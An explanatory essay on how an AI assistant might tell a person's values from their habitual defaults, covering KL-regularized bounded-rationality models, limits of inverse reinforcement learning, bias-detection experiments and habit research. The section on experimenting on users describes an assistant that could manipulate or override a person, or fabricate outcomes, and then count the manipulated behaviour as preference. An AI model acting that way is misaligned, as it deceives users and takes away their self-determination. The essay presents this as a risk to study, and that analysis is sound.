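# Which human tendencies an AI should treat as values and which as defaults

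## Values and defaults in a model of a person

An AI system can learn what people want by watching what they do. But people also act out of habit, custom, craving and rules of thumb, so a system that treats every pattern in their behavior as something they want will preserve patterns they would drop without regret. Its designers have to decide, for each pattern, whether the system should try to preserve it or only use it to predict what the user will do.

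Suppose an AI assistant makes a person a hot drink every morning. Over several months of choosing for themselves, with both tea and coffee in the cupboard, the person chose tea nine times in ten. This is a *tendency*, a regular pattern in what a person does or chooses, whether or not it expresses a value. A *value* is something the person cares about, which the assistant should still pursue if the person had unlimited time, attention and skill. A *default* is what the person does when spending little thought or effort.

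On an ordinary day, it makes no difference whether an assistant treats a person's tea drinking as a value or a default, since tea is the best guess either way. The distinction matters when something changes, such as the shop running out of tea. If tea is a value, the assistant should try another shop, pay a little more for delivery, or perhaps find a better tea than the person ever had time to look for. If tea is a default, the assistant can use it to predict that the kettle will go on at 6:55, and can fall back on it when it has nothing better to go on, but coffee will do, and there is no reason to spend the person's money to get tea. The distinction matters more as assistants become more capable. Once an assistant can provide any drink with no effort from the person, any practical reasons the person had for sticking with tea are gone, and the assistant has only the person's values to choose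 by.

The definition of a default concerns effort, so a default can be good or bad. Someone half awake who reaches for tea without thinking may be reaching for the right drink. Even if coffee would be slightly better, working that out every morning may take more effort than the improvement is worth. Other defaults do real harm, like the cigarette a smoker lights after dinner without noticing.

### The model

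The distinction becomes exact in a model from the theory of bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide when time, memory and computing effort are scarce. It has four ingredients. The *default policy*, π0, gives each action a the probability π0(a) that the person would take it without deliberating. The *policy*, π, gives the probabilities of what the person in fact does. The *reward*, r(a), is a number that stands for how much the person values the action. The *temperature*, λ, is the price of departing from the default. In each situation the person picks the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

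Σ π(a)·r(a) − λ·KL(π‖π0)

The sum on the left is the average reward. KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π0(a)), which measures how far the policy π departs from the default π0. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the policy puts more weight on actions that are rare under the default.

At the best policy, no small shift of probability from one action to another can bring a gain. That requires r(a) − λ·ln(π(a)/π0(a)) to have the same value for every action the person might take, and rearranging gives the solution:

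π(a) is proportional to π0(a)·exp(r(a)/λ)

The person starts from the default and tilts it towards what they value. When λ is very large, the person follows the default. As λ approaches zero, the default stops mattering and the person always takes the action they value most. In this model, "lifting the person's limits" means letting λ go to zero.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun gave the trade-off an axiomatic basis in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) and treated it more fully in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). In the 2012 paper, they start from the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that this cost depends only on how probable the narrower set was, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that improbable outcomes cost more than probable ones. It follows that the cost is proportional to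 minus the logarithm of the probability. With λ = 1, settling on an option that has an even chance under the default costs ln 2, or 0.69, while settling on one with a chance of 1 in 100 costs 4.61. The paper's title reflects a physical analogy in which pressing a gas molecule into a smaller part of its box takes work that follows the same logarithm.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a more everyday picture. Options come to mind at random, the habitual ones more often, and the person takes the first that seems good enough. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) uses a version of the "good enough" test in which the best option always passes and an option worse by d than the best passes with probability exp(−d/λ). Choices made this way follow the formula exactly,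 without the person having to compute a logarithm.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same penalty to game-playing systems, using imitated human play as the default in chess, Go, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) continued that work.

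*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has since used the method to train an actual assistant, which helps people build houses in the game Minecraft without access to the plan of the house. The researchers compared eight simulated human builders for use in training. The builders that only pursued reward were far too quick and predicted real players' moves badly; after ten minutes, one had finished the whole house, while human subjects had finished 80%. Pure imitation predicted moves well, but the best imitator had built only 41% by then. A builder that searched for reward with imitated play as its default predicted moves almost as well as the imitator and reached 75%. This is decent evidence that a model of a person needs both a reward and a default, although the imitation data came from only 18 recorded sessions with five people. The researchers also knew the reward in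 advance, as no household assistant does, because they gave each subject the goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. They therefore had only the default left to learn.

### Three readings of the same mornings

Nobody hands the assistant a blueprint of the tea drinker. For two options the solution of the model comes down to one line:

log-odds of the choices = log-odds of the default + (r(tea) − r(coffee))/λ

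The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If a person chooses tea nine times in ten, the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.20. With λ set to 1, the default's log-odds and the difference in value must add up to 2.20, and very different combinations of the two give that sum.

Suppose the default is even, so that without thinking this person would choose tea and coffee equally often. The default's log-odds are then zero, so the whole 2.20 has to come from value, which means tea is worth 2.20 more than coffee. This person still doesn't drink tea every day, because going from nine mornings in ten to all of them would raise the average reward by 0.22 but the penalty for departing from the default by 0.33.

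Suppose instead that the default is itself 90/10. It accounts for the full 2.20, and the two drinks are worth the same.

Or suppose the default is 99/1. Its log-odds are ln 99 = 4.60, which is more than the 2.20 needed to match the choices, so coffee must be worth 2.40 more than tea. In the search picture, this could describe a coffee lover from a family of tea drinkers, to whom tea occurs 99 times for every time coffee does. Coffee passes the test whenever it comes to mind and tea passes only one time in eleven, but tea comes to mind so often that the coffee lover still drinks it nine mornings in ten.

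| Default (tea/coffee) | Value of tea minus value of coffee | Cost of leaving the default, per morning | Assistant's choice once the limits are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +2.20 | 0.37 | always tea |
| 90/10 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| 99/1 | −2.40 | 0.14 | always coffee |

All three fit the record perfectly, as would any other default with its own matching difference in value, so more mornings would not help to choose between them. (Setting λ = 1 only fixes the units. With λ = 2, the differences in value would all double.) This is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that even someone who knows a policy exactly cannot recover a unique reward from it.

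The readings all fit the person's past choices and lead to different outcomes only when the assistant starts to help. An assistant that assumes an even default will serve only tea, and one that assumes a 99/1 default will serve only coffee. With a 90/10 default, the assistant can choose by price or anything else the person cares about. A wrong guess can leave the person worse off than having no assistant at all. If tea really is worth 2.20 more and the assistant serves only coffee, the person loses the tea they used to have nine mornings in ten. If they value coffee more and the assistant serves only tea, they lose the occasional coffee they used to have.

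The arithmetic is based on the assumptions that the burden of leaving the default disappears when the assistant takes over, and that this is purely a gain. Whether the person would ever have felt that burden is a separate question.

### Objections to KL as the measure of departure

The tidy solution depends on using KL to measure the distance from the default. One odd property of KL, as Gottwald and Braun (2018) point out in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, is that it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the default never takes. A person to whom cocoa never occurs will therefore never choose it, at any finite λ, however much they would love it. Ten years without cocoa therefore give the assistant no information about whether to offer some.

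Modellers often work around the problem by giving every action a tiny minimum default probability, but the minimum they choose affects the inferred values. Suppose a person picks a certain drink on one morning in a hundred. With λ = 1, the drink's inferred value is 6.9 units higher if the minimum is one in a million than if it is one in a thousand. That difference is about three times the gap between tea and coffee in the examples above.

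Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, raise two more objections to KL. The first is that it ignores how close actions are to each other. If someone takes two spoonfuls of sugar by default, a move to three is penalised as much as a move to ten, provided the default makes three and ten equally rare. The second is that KL is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. This matters in practice because some researchers use the reverse order. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars with a default fitted to 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised KL(π0‖π), which becomes infinite when the policy never does something the default sometimes does. Under this penalty, a tea drinker whose default includes occasional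 coffee but no cocoa could take up cocoa for a finite penalty but could not give up coffee entirely.

Evans and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance instead. If each distribution is a heap of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting how much earth moves and how far. It stays finite even when the default gives no probability to something the person does, and small changes in behaviour add little to it. They illustrate it with data from an experiment in which groups of four people decided, over 20 rounds, how many of 40 tokens to put into a common pool. Each token returned only 0.4 to the giver, so giving nothing earned the most, yet contributions fell slowly, and most players' expected contributions moved by fewer than five tokens from one round to the next. KL measured from the previous round's behaviour was infinite without a patch, while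 the Wasserstein distance stayed finite. The illustration is suggestive at best, because they took each player's policy to be the average of that player's past contributions. Averages move slowly by construction, so some of the slow change may come from the method.

The new measure also needs a distance between actions. There is an obvious one for spoonfuls of sugar but not for tea and coffee, so the fallback is to treat every pair of actions as equally far apart. With two drinks, the penalty is then proportional to the probability moved, so apart from exact ties, the person either stays at the default or switches entirely to the better drink. A 90/10 record could then come only from a 90/10 default, and either drink might be the more valuable one, by any amount up to the penalty for a full switch. Changing the measure has ruled out two of the three readings in the table without any new fact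 about the person, and the assistant still cannot tell which drink to serve.

### What belongs in the default policy

The formula includes no rule for finding π0, whichever distance measure it uses. Researchers choose π0 in several ways, and each in effect decides whether the tea drinker's habit counts as a value or a default.

The simplest default is an even one. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) uses it because it makes few assumptions. The paper found that the KL cost of a plan modestly predicts how long people hesitate before their first step in a maze. Across 50 mazes, this cost accounted for 12% of the variation in average reaction times, against less than 1% for the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to consider. For inferring what someone cares about, however, an even default is drastic because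 it leaves value as the only possible explanation of any regularity, so tea is worth 2.20 more by assumption.

An even default also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the cupboard holds one tin of tea and three tins of coffee, each a different brand, and the person spreads the coffee mornings equally over the brands. An even default over the four tins gives tea a quarter of the probability, and the same mornings now imply that tea is worth 3.30 more than any of the coffees. *LESS is More* (2020) tested a related weakness in a browser experiment on choices between routes. The standard model predicts that adding two near-copies of the route on the right will draw people away from the route on the left. In the comparison the paper illustrates, participants' choices were closer to the predictions of a rival model that discounts near-copies.

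Another approach is to learn the default from the agent's past actions. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses a running average of those actions across all situations. If the only data are the tea drinker's mornings, the default settles at 90/10 and the preference for tea disappears from the model. The paper's tests are simulations of agents crossing small grids, so they offer no evidence that people's defaults form this way.

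Gottwald and Braun find that the best default for a limited agent is again an average, taken over the agent's own behaviour in all the situations it meets. In Grau-Moya and Braun's simulations, agents with limited resources ended up with defaults concentrated on the few actions that earned high rewards across environments. Such a default is the best guide available to an agent with no time to think, which makes the earlier point about mistakes precise. But a default formed this way also reflects the person's values, which makes the two labels harder to apply. The tea drinker may reach for tea without thinking because tea suited them on most of the mornings when they did think, and an assistant that discounts the pattern as a mere default ignores that evidence of what they value.

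The term "default policy" is common in reinforcement learning. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) defines it as behaviour in the absence of information about the goal. The method hides part of the situation from the default policy, which then learns what works on average without that information. The modeller decides what to hide. Suppose the tea drinker's coffee mornings nearly all follow a bad night. If the default policy takes sleep as an input, it includes the switch to coffee, and no value is needed to explain it. If the modeller hides the sleep data, the default is 90% tea and 10% coffee every day, and coffee after a bad night counts as a departure that the model can explain only by something the person cares about.

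## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

The tea drinker's record fits three readings because the assistant has to infer both the default and the difference in value from a single number, nine mornings in ten. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching the person in more situations is not enough to solve this problem, nor is choosing the simplest explanation of what the assistant sees.

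### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, habit, haste and bias. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, p(R) = π, and the assistant has to work backwards from π to p and R. To make this as easy as possible, they suppose that the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing more by watching.

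Even then, any reward fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the assistant does, some reward it cannot rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

A planner that ignores the reward looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy for cheats is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three *degenerate* pairs that fit any behaviour:

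- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner just produces the observed routine.
- The person always gets exactly what they want. The reward is 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person always gets it wrong. The reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest.

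The first pair treats every tendency as a default and the second treats every tendency as a value. Both are about as simple as an explanation can be. In any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few short instructions. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the true pair and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

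The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. It holds for languages that can express operations like "take the maximum" and "change the sign" briefly, as ordinary ones do. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, so a pair that matches one set of judgements must contain information that the behaviour lacks. The argument is plausible, but little depends on it, because simplicity would give no reason to choose the true pair over the degenerate ones even if they were equally simple.

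Changing how simplicity is measured doesn't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum. So does counting only the planner's complexity or only the reward's, since each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as an account in which a tea drinker acts purely from routine on weekdays and purely from desire on weekends.

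The assistant needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as good for the person that observation alone cannot supply. People routinely judge what others want and where they slip up, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind. The model of the tea drinker already contains one, because it assumes that λ is positive. No record of breakfasts could rule out a negative λ, which would make the same formula describe a person who tends to choose what they value less. A tea drinker with an even default would then value coffee more than tea, by 2.20.

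Their paper also considers whether observing how someone makes a decision would reveal what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and calls his bet. She may want his money and have called because her cards are strong, or she may hope to seduce him by letting him win and have called because his confident play suggests that his cards are stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. An observer who could see which reason she acted on would know what she wants, but would first have to work out what the parts of her brain represent, and that requires further assumptions.

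### What more environments recover

Behaviour is much more informative once the planner is fixed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how informative it is for the previous section's model with a known λ and an even default. They study sequences of choices in which an action also affects the situation the person faces next. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

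Suppose coffee makes the tea drinker jittery in the afternoon. Choosing tea nine times in ten might then reflect a liking for the taste or a dislike of the jitters, and the choice depends only on the total. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, one can pick any number v(s) for each situation s, to stand for how good it is to be in that situation with the future included. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy:

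r(s,a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. So even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves one free number per situation. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions, the reward has n·k numbers, but the policy has only n·(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each situation must sum to one.

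Many existing methods remove this freedom through unstated assumptions. Cao and colleagues point out that one popular family, for example, assumes that the person cares only about immediate rewards. Such a method would attribute the tea drinker's whole 2.20 to taste.

A second environment can separate taste from the effect of the jitters. Suppose the shop starts selling a decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same and causes no jitters, and the person now chooses tea six times in ten. Both drinks now lead to equally good afternoons, so the log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.41 measure taste alone, and the other 1.79 came from the jitters. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can determine a reward, up to a constant added to every action, from the policies it produces under two discount factors or under two sufficiently different sets of consequences. The constant doesn't affect any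 choice.

Two environments are "sufficiently different" if no change to the numbers v(s), other than adding the same amount to all of them, alters the inferred reward identically in both. This usually holds when actions have varied effects, because there is one equation for each combination of situation and action but only two unknowns per situation. If the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. If no reward fits both policies, the observer knows that the model is wrong. A single environment can be enough if the person is working towards a known deadline with a known final reward and their actions lead to enough different situations.

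### An unknown default

All of this assumes an even default. Without that assumption, the recovery stops halfway. The step is not in Cao and colleagues' paper, but it follows in one line from the definition of KL:

Σ π·r − λ·KL(π‖π0) = Σ π·(r + λ·ln π0) − λ·Σ π·ln π

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is what a person with an even default would maximise if their reward were r + λ·ln π0. A person with reward r and default π0 therefore acts exactly like a person with no habits and reward r + λ·ln π0. This is true in every environment as long as the default stays the same, so watching the person in more environments recovers the sum but does not separate its two parts.

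In the tea example, the two drinks differ by 2.20 in this sum on all three readings. The decaffeinated coffee separated the effect of the jitters from everything else, but the remaining 0.41 that looked like taste could still be habit.

### Changing how much a person thinks

The two parts of the sum do respond differently to λ. In the log-odds of the person's choices, the default's contribution is fixed, while the difference in value is divided by λ. If something halves λ from 1 to ½, the three readings no longer agree:

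| Default (tea/coffee) | Value of tea minus value of coffee | Tea chosen at λ = 1 | Tea chosen at λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 90/10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 99/1 | −2.40 | 90% | 45% |

If the log-odds are L1 before the change and L2 after it, the difference in value is L2 − L1 and the default's log-odds are 2·L1 − L2. The assistant can tell which drink the person values more without knowing how far λ fell, because any fall moves choices towards that drink. Someone who truly prefers coffee would be easy to identify quickly, since they would choose it on about 11 of 20 mornings. It is harder to distinguish someone who truly prefers tea from someone with no preference. The tea drinker would go all 20 mornings without coffee 78% of the time, and the person with no preference would do so 12% of the time.

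An assistant might lower λ by giving the person more time to choose, or fewer other things to think about. For the test to work, the extra time must change only λ, the default must stay the same, and more thought must bring the person closer to their values.

If the first assumption fails, the test can give a completely wrong result. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists infer preferences from choices, and shows that these economists' models lead to the same choice formula by another route. In those models the person never makes a mistake, but their tastes vary from day to day in ways the observer cannot see, and the quantity in the place of λ measures how much they vary. When such a person chooses coffee one morning in ten, coffee is the right drink for that morning. More time to think would change nothing, so tea would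 stay at 90%, and the result would be classified as a 90/10 default with no preference. In fact this person values tea more, by 2.20 on average, and an assistant that served whichever drink was cheaper would be wrong most mornings.

The second assumption is safest over short periods. If defaults are running averages of past behaviour, as in some of the models described earlier, months of careful choices will also change the default.

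Both assumptions are claims about how minds work, and experiments can provide evidence about them. Suppose the assistant tries three amounts of thinking time on several unrelated choices, and the same λ governs them all. If the second increase in time shifts the log-odds of choosing tea over coffee half as much as the first did, the same should be true for choosing the bus over a bicycle. Failing this check would be strong evidence against the assumptions, although passing it would not prove them.

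The third assumption is normative. Suppose the person's tea drinking falls from 90% to 45% when they have more time. Two explanations fit these choices equally well. The more natural one is that they prefer coffee and now have time to notice. The other, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair again, is that they love tea but talk themselves out of it when they think too long, perhaps because coffee seems more sophisticated. The first assumption is partly normative too, because if thinking changes what the person cares about, someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later concerns count.

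### Errors in the model of the person

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of how values turn into choices will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or to badly wrong ones. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved.

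*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) gives an example where the error hurts the person. It simulates people whose choices come from a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. System 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. System 2 accounts for a diet and values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The person maximises system 2's reward minus a cost of self-control, which is ψ times the system 1 reward the person gives up. System 1's favourite plays much the same role as a default. Choosing the donut yields −1 and choosing the kale yields 1 − ψ, so the person takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

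Choosing in advance is easier, because system 1 discounts the future more steeply. In the simulations, ψ is 5, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.6 for system 1 and by 0.99 for system 2. With these numbers, a person takes the donut when choosing a snack for now or for one step ahead, but takes the kale when choosing for two steps ahead.

On a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, the simulated people take a detour around the donut to reach the kale, but eat the donut if they start close to it. The paper applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats people as rational, to 50 walks from every starting square and supplied the true discount factors. The method inferred that the people like donuts, because a rational person near a donut would eat it only if they liked it. An assistant using this inference would bring a donut rather than nothing, which would leave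 the person worse off by system 2's measure.

Inference with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 likes donuts. But a slightly wrong two-system model could fail as badly as the rational one. The paper had two versions of the two-system model, which differed only in whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will resist temptation later. Fitting the version without anticipation to people who do anticipate gave the wrong answer again, while fitting the version with anticipation to people who don't still got the order of preferences right.

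The simulated people have two systems by design, so the results don't show that real people do. The finding of harm also depends on treating system 2's reward as the person's true one, an assumption the paper states openly. The detour is good evidence of a conflict, since a rational person would have no reason to take it. But it is no evidence about which side the assistant should serve, because someone who values enjoyment over health could see the same detour and conclude that the assistant should bring the donut.

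The example also shows a problem with the λ test. An easy way to give the tea drinker more time to think is to ask the night before. But choosing in advance also weakens immediate temptations, so a change in their answer might not be due to the extra thought.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is learning by experience. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice vanishes over time, it can learn at most which action is best. A person who settles on tea may act the same way whether coffee is nearly as good or far worse. The observer can estimate the whole reward if the learner's choices follow the earlier model's formula, with an even default and improving estimates of the reward.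 But it would then interpret any habit as a preference.

### Exposing a bias by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different hidden cause of behaviour, misperceived outcomes. A user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of success. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw (Thompson sampling). They then update their beliefs correctly, but based on what they think happened. The observer sees the choices but never the outcomes.

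The first kind of bias is static, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user believes. The user registers a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the user experiences a rate of u·μ + v·(1 − μ). An unbiased user in a world where that is the true rate would have the same experiences. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two users start with the same beliefs and follow the same rule, their choices have identical probabilities over any length of time. A method that uses only their choices therefore can't tell the two users apart any better than guessing.

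Their simulations gave the same result. In six set-ups, with 20,000 simulated histories of 500 choices each, trained classifiers identified the biased user between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In one set-up u was 0.3 and v was 0.8, so the better an option really was, the worse it seemed. Even a user who kept learning to prefer the worst option looked the same as a sensible user in a different world. An observer who could also see the outcomes learned to tell the users apart. Seeing outcomes would help an assistant whose user misjudges train times, but it would help less with tea, where the outcome that matters is how much the person enjoyed it.

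The second kind is a confirmation bias, which does depend on belief. Users always notice successes, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. They notice a failure with probability at most C·(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate they expect, C is positive and p is greater than 1. There is a positive probability that they stick with an inferior option forever, provided their starting beliefs don't make the other options look too close to certain success. In one simulation, users' starting beliefs favoured an option that succeeded half the time over one that succeeded 80% of the time, and 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got trapped on the inferior option. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. Nobody yet knows whether this kind of bias can be detected just by watching users.

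An observer can detect the bias by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user fails to take in the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is already confident enough in the option, the observer can identify the bias from the user's next choice after a finite run of failures, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. For a 10% chance of error, their formula gave a run of 260 failures in the case they simulated. In the simulations, the observer could tell biased and unbiased users apart about as reliably after 16 rounds when it also forced the user to keep choosing the option, and after 27 when the user chose freely.

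The bias in that case was extreme, since the user had only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of noticing a failure at the start of the test. The method kept working in simulations with biases well outside the range the theorem covers, but the paper includes no tests on people. The method also doesn't solve the static case. If a user sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures look the same to them as to an unbiased user, so forcing failures doesn't reveal the static bias.

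People can also have good reasons to stick with something that keeps failing. A person who keeps going to the same café after sixteen bad cups of tea may be fond of the owner. The test would class them as biased because its model doesn't include that motive. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and other motives could drive real choices, and that their guarantees hold only within the assumed model.

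### Experimenting on the user

Both tests intervene in somebody's life to see what they do, but one is much more intrusive. Giving a person ten extra minutes to choose a drink barely inconveniences them. Hiding the tea takes away something they may value, and pretending that the shop has run out is a lie. People who have no bias to discover are also burdened. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, unbiased users went through 16 forced failures on average in the forced version of the test and about 10 in the other.

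Biechy and colleagues would ban fabricated outcomes and limit the tests to low-stakes settings, with the user's consent and counter-evidence the user can verify. This seems right, but it gives up much of the method's power, since their theorem relies on an observer who can make an option fail at will. They also warn that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate users and drive some away, and an observer could easily mistake annoyance for a change of belief.

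Asking for consent creates a measurement problem. A person who knows that the assistant is checking whether they really like tea will think about tea more than usual, and may choose what they want to be seen choosing. The assistant could ask for general permission in advance without announcing which mornings it will vary. This would still be mostly honest, and the person would not know in advance which mornings were tests.

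Letting a system both change behaviour and interpret it creates a more serious danger. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. In their formal version, the assistant can leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that it perfectly serves some new reward. The assistant assigns a small probability to the new behaviour showing what the person really wants. But it also chooses the new reward, and it can choose one that is very easy to satisfy and only slightly reduces the person's original reward. The possible gain can then be large enough to make up for the small probability, so an assistant that maximises expected reward will override the person.

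Even an assistant that knew a person's true reward would still have an incentive to take control if that person were less than fully rational, because it could pursue the reward better than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. Until some formalism does, limits on what an assistant may do to its user must come from something other than its estimate of what the user wants.

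## Habits and routines

Habits look like the clearest defaults, because people act on them with little thought. Psychologists use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. According to *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment*, their definitions converge on behaviour that a person has repeated often and does automatically in response to cues in a stable setting. A tea drinker has a habit in this sense if seeing the kettle in the kitchen prompts them to reach for the tea tin without having to decide first.

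A routine that someone plans and keeps can look exactly like a habit. Another tea drinker might choose to make tea in the same place at 6:55 every morning because it gives them a quiet quarter of an hour before the children wake, and would stop if that reason went away. The same paper cites a study by Maher and colleagues in which stable surroundings went with more physical activity but not with stronger habits. This may be because some people exercise deliberately under unchanging conditions. An assistant that records only times and places could not tell these people from those who exercise out of habit.

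In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) asked people to report every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted an action as habitual if the person did it almost daily in a stable context. People tended to think about something else during habitual actions and about what they were doing during other actions. A wandering mind therefore suggests a habit rather than a deliberate routine, but the person may still value the action, as when a parent plaits a child's hair while planning a meeting.

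Some researchers define habit more broadly. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* treats regularity as the core of habit, so attending mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights on leaving a room. By that definition, even an action someone looks forward to for weeks can be a habit. The narrower definition is more useful for separating values from defaults because it covers only actions that people take without much thought.

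### How much of daily life is habitual

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. They separated two roles of habit that earlier estimates had combined. Habit can *instigate* an action, so that the person starts it without deciding to, and it can help the person *execute* an action smoothly once started. Habit instigated 65% of the behaviours and helped execute 88%, while 76% matched what the person intended. Only instigation bears much on the question of values, because people can also use habit to carry out something they chose carefully, such as driving to a friend's house.

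In AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), the co-author Grace Vincent stresses that habits mostly agree with intentions, but this agreement is no evidence that people's habits follow their intentions. Habit instigated 65% of all behaviours, and 76% matched an intention. If habit and intention were unrelated, 49% of behaviours would be both habitual and intended, slightly more than the 46% the researchers found. Intentions matched 71% of the habitual behaviours and, the remaining figures imply, 86% of the others. People intend most of what they do, and their habitual actions are, if anything, a little less likely to be intended than their actions overall.

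All of this relies on self-report, which is a problem when measuring things people do without noticing. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* says questionnaires may not capture unconscious processes precisely. The news article *Life on autopilot*, which gives the number of sampled moments as 3,755, adds that being asked can make people more reflective. People might also infer their intentions from what they find themselves doing, which would inflate the 76%.

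When habit and intention conflict, neither reliably determines what people do. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, habitual snackers reported eating more snacks over two weeks, and people who intended to avoid snacks reported eating fewer. Habit strength made no detectable difference to how strongly intentions predicted snacking. The researchers suggest that someone with both a snacking habit and an intention to avoid snacks might follow the habit on some occasions and resist it on others, depending on their attention and other goals. They could not test this because they had only each person's two-week total.

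### Stored reward or repetition

How much a habit reveals about a person's values depends on how the habit forms. The prevailing account in computational neuroscience is that a habit is a stored estimate of reward. Each time a person acts, they adjust their estimate of how rewarding that action is, and later they take the action with the highest estimate without thinking about its consequences. This is called *model-free* reinforcement learning. In *model-based* learning, the person works out the consequences each time they choose, using what they know about cause and effect.

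*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) revives the older idea that habits form through repetition alone. In its model, taking an action strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the outcome. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed this mechanism in 1911 as the law of exercise, alongside his law of effect, which held that rewarding outcomes make an action more likely.

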